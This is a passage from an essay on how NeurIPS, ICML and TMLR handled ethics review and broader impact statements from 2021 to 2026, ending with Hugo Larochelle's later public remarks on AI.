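Some flags are false alarms. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. Their total of 500 differs from the 474 that NeurIPS gave a year later, and the two accounts also divide the papers differently between the tracks. In the main track, 115 of the flags named no specific problem, and the ethics chairs found no apparent issue in 103 of those papers. They confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81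 datasets papers. Four of these had issues severe enough that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, leaving the final decision to the track chairs. People were still asking that year whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for an ethical problem alone, although the 2020 call had already allowed this.

The 2022 organisers drafted a provisional code of ethics, and NeurIPS (2023) published the finished Code of Ethics before the next round of reviewing. The share of flagged papers then fell from 4.37 to 3.77 percent overall, and from 25 to 11 percent in the datasets track, even though submissions to that track more than doubled. The ethics chairs believed researchers were taking ethics more seriously, which may partly explain the fall. NeurIPS had also begun to require main-track reviewers to name a specific area of concern, which probably discouraged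 careless flags in that track. The overall rate rose again a year later, when NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flagged papers, nearly twice as many as in 2023.

The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but omits the number of papers that reviewers flagged. Main-track submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

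In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to assess up to five papers each. The reviewers recommend changes, but only the main program committee decides what to accept. The committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code, but only in rare situations, and in past cases the organisers gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit. As written, this policy sets a higher bar for rejection than in 2020. It answers only part of Fortnow's objection. Anyone can now read the criteria, but an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree, so outsiders still cannot examine the rejections.

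### How authors and ethics reviewers differ

More ethics reviews were public in 2021, so researchers could compare them with what authors wrote. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, and a random sample of 231 impact statements. In 2021 NeurIPS only encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, and about a third of the papers discussed their effects on society. The researchers also wrote that NeurIPS could not reject papers solely on ethical grounds in 2020. The call for papers and the four rejections contradict this, and the researchers may have been thinking of the promise about impact statements.

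Authors often described harm as something outside their control. In 14 percent of the statements, they wrote about malicious users, and in others they left the problem to practitioners or future research. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 2 percent they had already put one into practice.

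Ethics reviewers asked for such measures more often, in 27 percent of their reviews. In 51 percent, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material and only 6 percent recommended removing any. One reviewer, for example, suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. The comparison between 27 and 11 percent is uneven because ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers, which were more likely to involve a harm that could be reduced.

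Authors and ethics reviewers both sometimes attributed a problem to a whole area of research. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy issues but expected its own work to add no new harm. An ethics reviewer said much the same about a method for training models on health data held in different places, but still asked the authors to explain how known privacy criticisms applied to their work. Ethics reviewers were not always this strict. One argued that a single team should not have to answer for using questionable datasets that were already well established.

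Authors responded to 56 of the 96 reviews, and every response showed some willingness to make changes. One team agreed to replace a withdrawn collection of images, which it said it had used because an earlier paper had. These authors were probably more cooperative than most, since the public reviews came mainly from accepted papers, and authors responded to only 31 percent of the 452 ethics reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted in 2021. Liu and colleagues pointed out that NeurIPS checked for the recommended changes only in papers it had accepted conditionally.

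## Later rules on impact statements and Larochelle's later remarks

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers expanded the ethics review but dropped the compulsory broader impact section. That year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had concluded authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in writing about it. They drew on authors' answers to a survey about the 2020 conference, discussion at its workshop on broader impacts, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the NeurIPS community.

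The wish for guidance fits Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, in which nearly all respondents asked for examples. The wish for flexibility is harder to check because the chairs gave no figures from their own survey. They called the 2020 measures "a huge step forward" and did not present the change as a retreat.

### From a section to a checklist

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist on reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat an experiment and get the same result. The 2021 chairs used it as the model for the new format, widening it to cover research ethics, the limitations of the work and its possible negative effects on society. They put this paper checklist in the template for formatting papers, hoping that authors would think about the questions while still writing.

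Every submission had to include the completed checklist. Authors answered each question yes, no or "n/a" and could add a short justification or point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs generally preferred a yes, but they expected some authors to answer no and promised that this would not be grounds for rejection. They also said they would tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about limitations and negative effects. If reviewers followed this instruction, candid authors faced less of the risk Hullman had described, though reviewers could still flag a paper for ethics review.

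In the 2021 checklist, the chairs also narrowed the subject to negative outcomes, such as disinformation, surveillance or the environmental harm from training very large models. Authors in 2020 had to discuss good outcomes as well, which gave them more of an opening to advertise their work.

From 2021, authors could put the discussion of impact wherever it fitted best. Unlike in 2020, it counted toward the page limit, so it took up space they could have used for another experiment. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to social impact in the extra space, but did not require it.

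Liu and colleagues found that most 2021 papers did not discuss their effects on society. The loss of free space may be part of the reason, but NeurIPS had also made the discussion voluntary and removed the separate heading, so their figure doesn't show which change mattered most.

### NeurIPS and ICML rules in 2025 and 2026

The basic rule at NeurIPS has hardly changed since. In its 2025 FAQ, NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider negative effects, and the handbook from NeurIPS (2026) repeats this almost word for word. The limit is still nine pages, or ten for accepted papers. Confusingly, authors may put the discussion in the supplemental material, which normally falls outside the page limit, but must also keep it within that limit.

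The checklist has become stricter. The 2026 template has 16 questions, and NeurIPS asks for a one- or two-sentence justification after every answer, including "n/a". NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist and publishes the final answers with the paper. In 2021 it only encouraged authors to publish their answers themselves.

Question 10 covers broader impacts and again includes positive effects. Authors who answer no or "n/a" have to explain why their work has no social impact or why they do not discuss it. NeurIPS advises them to consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse.

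NeurIPS still generally accepts "no" as an answer, but it warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavourably when the question is whether the abstract matches the results or whether others could reproduce the experiments. It gives no such warning about broader impacts, so an author who is short of time has good reason to deal with the scientific questions first, much as authors did in 2020. NeurIPS has also kept its advice to reviewers about candour, which it gave to reviewers of datasets and evaluations in 2026.

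The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a rule much closer to the original one. For its 2026 meeting in Seoul, ICML required every paper to include an impact statement in a separate section before the references, which didn't count toward the eight-page limit. The wording closely follows the 2020 NeurIPS call, and ICML refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for tips.

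ICML also supplies a ready-made statement for papers whose consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. Authors who use it acknowledge many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is more honest than the sentence NeurIPS offered in 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence, but it is no more informative. ICML reminds these authors that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

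The ICML impact statement has a more specific purpose for some papers. In its ethics guidance for 2025, ICML told authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the statement. Authors can do so from what they know about their own data, without having to predict anything.

### The rule at Larochelle's journal

Larochelle founded Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) with Kyunghyun Cho of New York University and Raia Hadsell, a program chair of NeurIPS 2020. The journal publishes short papers of the kind researchers usually send to conferences, but takes submissions throughout the year. Its editors accept a paper if the evidence supports the claims and at least some readers would be interested, even if the contribution is modest.

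Hadsell stepped down as editor-in-chief in January 2024 and Cho a year later. Larochelle was the last of the founders to leave, on 1 January 2026, and Laurent Charlin became an editor-in-chief the same day. Larochelle had succeeded Charlin, then acting scientific director of Mila, four months earlier. All three founders now sit on the advisory board.

TMLR requires a broader impact statement only if the work "carries a significant risk of harm". The statement must describe possible positive and negative effects concisely and concretely, and discuss ways of reducing the harm. Papers can be any length, so a statement doesn't take space away from results.

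TMLR adapted its ethics guidelines from the ones NeurIPS wrote in 2021. They quote Hecht and his co-authors on why researchers can't assume that their work does more good than harm, and list seven kinds of harm, including injury, surveillance, deception and damage to people's livelihoods. They don't define how likely or serious a harm must be to count as significant. The instructions for authors require a discussion of potential harms only for risky work, although the guidelines end with an expectation that, read alone, seems to apply to every submission.

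Authors make the first judgement about risk when they decide whether to write a statement. Reviewers then raise any concerns about broader impact, and an action editor, similar to an area chair at a conference, decides whether to accept the paper. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the action editor should contact the editors-in-chief if the paper needs a reviewer with expertise in ethics, or if the action editor suspects that no statement could make the work acceptable.

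TMLR has not set a penalty for leaving out a required statement. Reviewers' comments on impact are mainly meant to help authors improve the paper, and the journal rejects papers on these grounds only in rare cases where authors have violated key ethical principles. An action editor could accept the paper with minor revisions, ask for a statement, and check the new version before publication, much as an area chair did after a conditional acceptance at NeurIPS. The policies permit this but do not require it.

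TMLR is more open than NeurIPS about the papers it rejects. A submission becomes public once an action editor has assigned reviewers, and the reviews become public once they are all in. The submission stays online even if the journal rejects it, so outsiders can read what reviewers objected to. Fortnow could not do this for the four papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2020. Papers that an action editor rejects before review do not become public.

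The journal's rule also affects papers presented at NeurIPS. The 2026 conference has a track for journal papers, and 64 of the 88 selected came from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). TMLR had already reviewed those 64 under its own, narrower requirement.

Larochelle and Hadsell both signed the 2020 call for papers, which required a statement from everyone, and then ran TMLR, which requires one from far fewer authors. The TMLR rule is weak evidence of Larochelle's private opinion, and doesn't show that he or Hadsell had changed their minds, because it was a joint editorial decision about one journal. Cho was also a founding editor, and NeurIPS itself had dropped the compulsory section by the time it wrote the guidelines that TMLR adapted.

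### Two invented papers under three rules

Imagine a paper that proves that a common algorithm for training neural networks converges, meaning that it settles on a solution, within a certain number of steps. Another team has a method for generating realistic pictures of a person's face from three photographs. The two teams would have to write very different things:

| Rule | Convergence proof | Face generation |
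|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A section, which may say only that the question does not apply | A section on benefits and harms, with no minimum length |
| NeurIPS 2021 checklist | An answer, most likely "n/a" | An answer, which may be "no" |
| TMLR | Nothing | A statement on benefits, harms and ways of reducing them, if the risk is significant |

Readers would learn little about the proof's social effects under any of these rules, and at TMLR they could not even tell whether its authors had considered them. This is probably a small loss. NeurIPS now uses a very similar example in its template, telling authors they need not mention that a generic optimisation algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster.

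None of the three rules covers the combined effect of many such papers. If fifty proofs and algorithms together halve the cost of training a model, each team can truthfully write that its own contribution made almost no difference. TMLR acknowledges in its ethics guidelines that impact often comes from progress accumulated over many papers, but an author cannot do much to address this in a statement about a single paper.

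The face-generation paper is a harder test. In 2020 it would have had to mention harm, but one sentence about film-making and another about malicious users would have been enough. The paper would not have had to propose any protection against misuse.

Under the 2021 checklist, the same team could have answered "no" on negative effects, or mentioned disinformation in half a sentence to save space for its pictures. It would not have had to discuss benefits, so readers would have had less to weigh against the harm. The team would have to provide more information under the 2026 checklist, which has separate questions about safeguards for image generators and other easily misused models, and about the licences for existing data.

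TMLR's rule would require the most of this team, but only if someone applies it. The authors ought to recognise their method in the ethics guidelines, which mention the impersonation of public figures, and they would then have to suggest ways of reducing the harm. But they might persuade themselves that their generator adds no significant risk because existing ones already pose the same danger. A statement would then depend on a reviewer or the action editor noticing, which is unreliable given how inconsistently NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers in 2021.

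### What Larochelle has said since 2020

Larochelle discussed the founding of TMLR in two podcasts in 2023. TWIML AI's *Towards Improved Transfer Learning with Hugo Larochelle* covered it in May, alongside his research on language models and code completion. In July, Daniel Bashir interviewed him for The Gradient Podcast. The outline of that episode, *Hugo Larochelle: Deep Learning as Science*, lists five and a half minutes on the journal's creation and motivations, followed by about two on doing good science and building research groups. Neither episode's description mentions impact statements or ethics review, and neither do the aims on the journal's front page, which are about technical correctness, speed and openness.

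Larochelle left Google partly because of concerns about openness. In a November 2025 interview with Hemmadi for The Logic, a Canadian business site, he said the company had become more resistant to publishing its research and working with academics. He thought this was understandable given the commercial competition, but said it created a "misalignment" with his own interest in open scientific exchange.

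This is his clearest comment on research practice, and it points to a limit of all the rules above. Conferences and journals can ask for an impact statement only when researchers submit a paper, so a company that keeps its results private doesn't have to write one.

Larochelle still has ties to industry. According to Mila, where he directs research, he is also scientific lead at Adaption Labs and advises two startups. He told Hemmadi that academics could work on problems that companies focus on less, such as training models with much less energy, and on uses in health care and the environment that may not soon become big businesses. One of his own projects estimates the number and species of trees in a forest from drone footage, which could help check whether forests planted to absorb carbon actually exist.

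Larochelle has spoken only briefly about the risks of AI. In BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, he described himself as "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but said the technology was ready for businesses to adopt widely. He also wants to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption.

He was more specific in a November 2025 keynote on AI and journalism on Parliament Hill in Ottawa. World Press Freedom Canada (2025) reported that he compared AI to an intern whose work needs supervision and fact-checking, and gave the example of a system that mistook satire from The Onion for real news. He warned that publishers lose income when people read AI-generated summaries without clicking through to the articles. He also described the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as an AI fake.

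Larochelle identified who would lose and how, the kind of detail that many authors left out of their statements in 2020. The liar's dividend would belong in a statement on the invented face-generation method. But he was talking to journalists about products already in use, and describing their effects is easier than predicting those of a new method. The report of his speech doesn't mention any rules for research papers.

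His statements in Mila's announcements are less informative. In Mila (2026), on a partnership with Anthropic, he said that access to the company's models would speed up many kinds of work at the institute, including "the science of responsible and safe AI". In Mila's *Canada's national AI strategy*, he welcomed the central place of research in the federal government's plans. In a joint message in Mila's *Impact report 2024 2025*, he and Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, promised to combine technical expertise with "critical reflection on AI's broader societal role". This is close to one aim of the 2020 statements, but the message is about education at Mila.

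Larochelle does not assess the broader impact statement or the ethics review in any of these interviews and statements, though he may have done so elsewhere. The reporters were mostly writing about his new job and had little reason to ask about a rule NeurIPS had dropped more than four years earlier.
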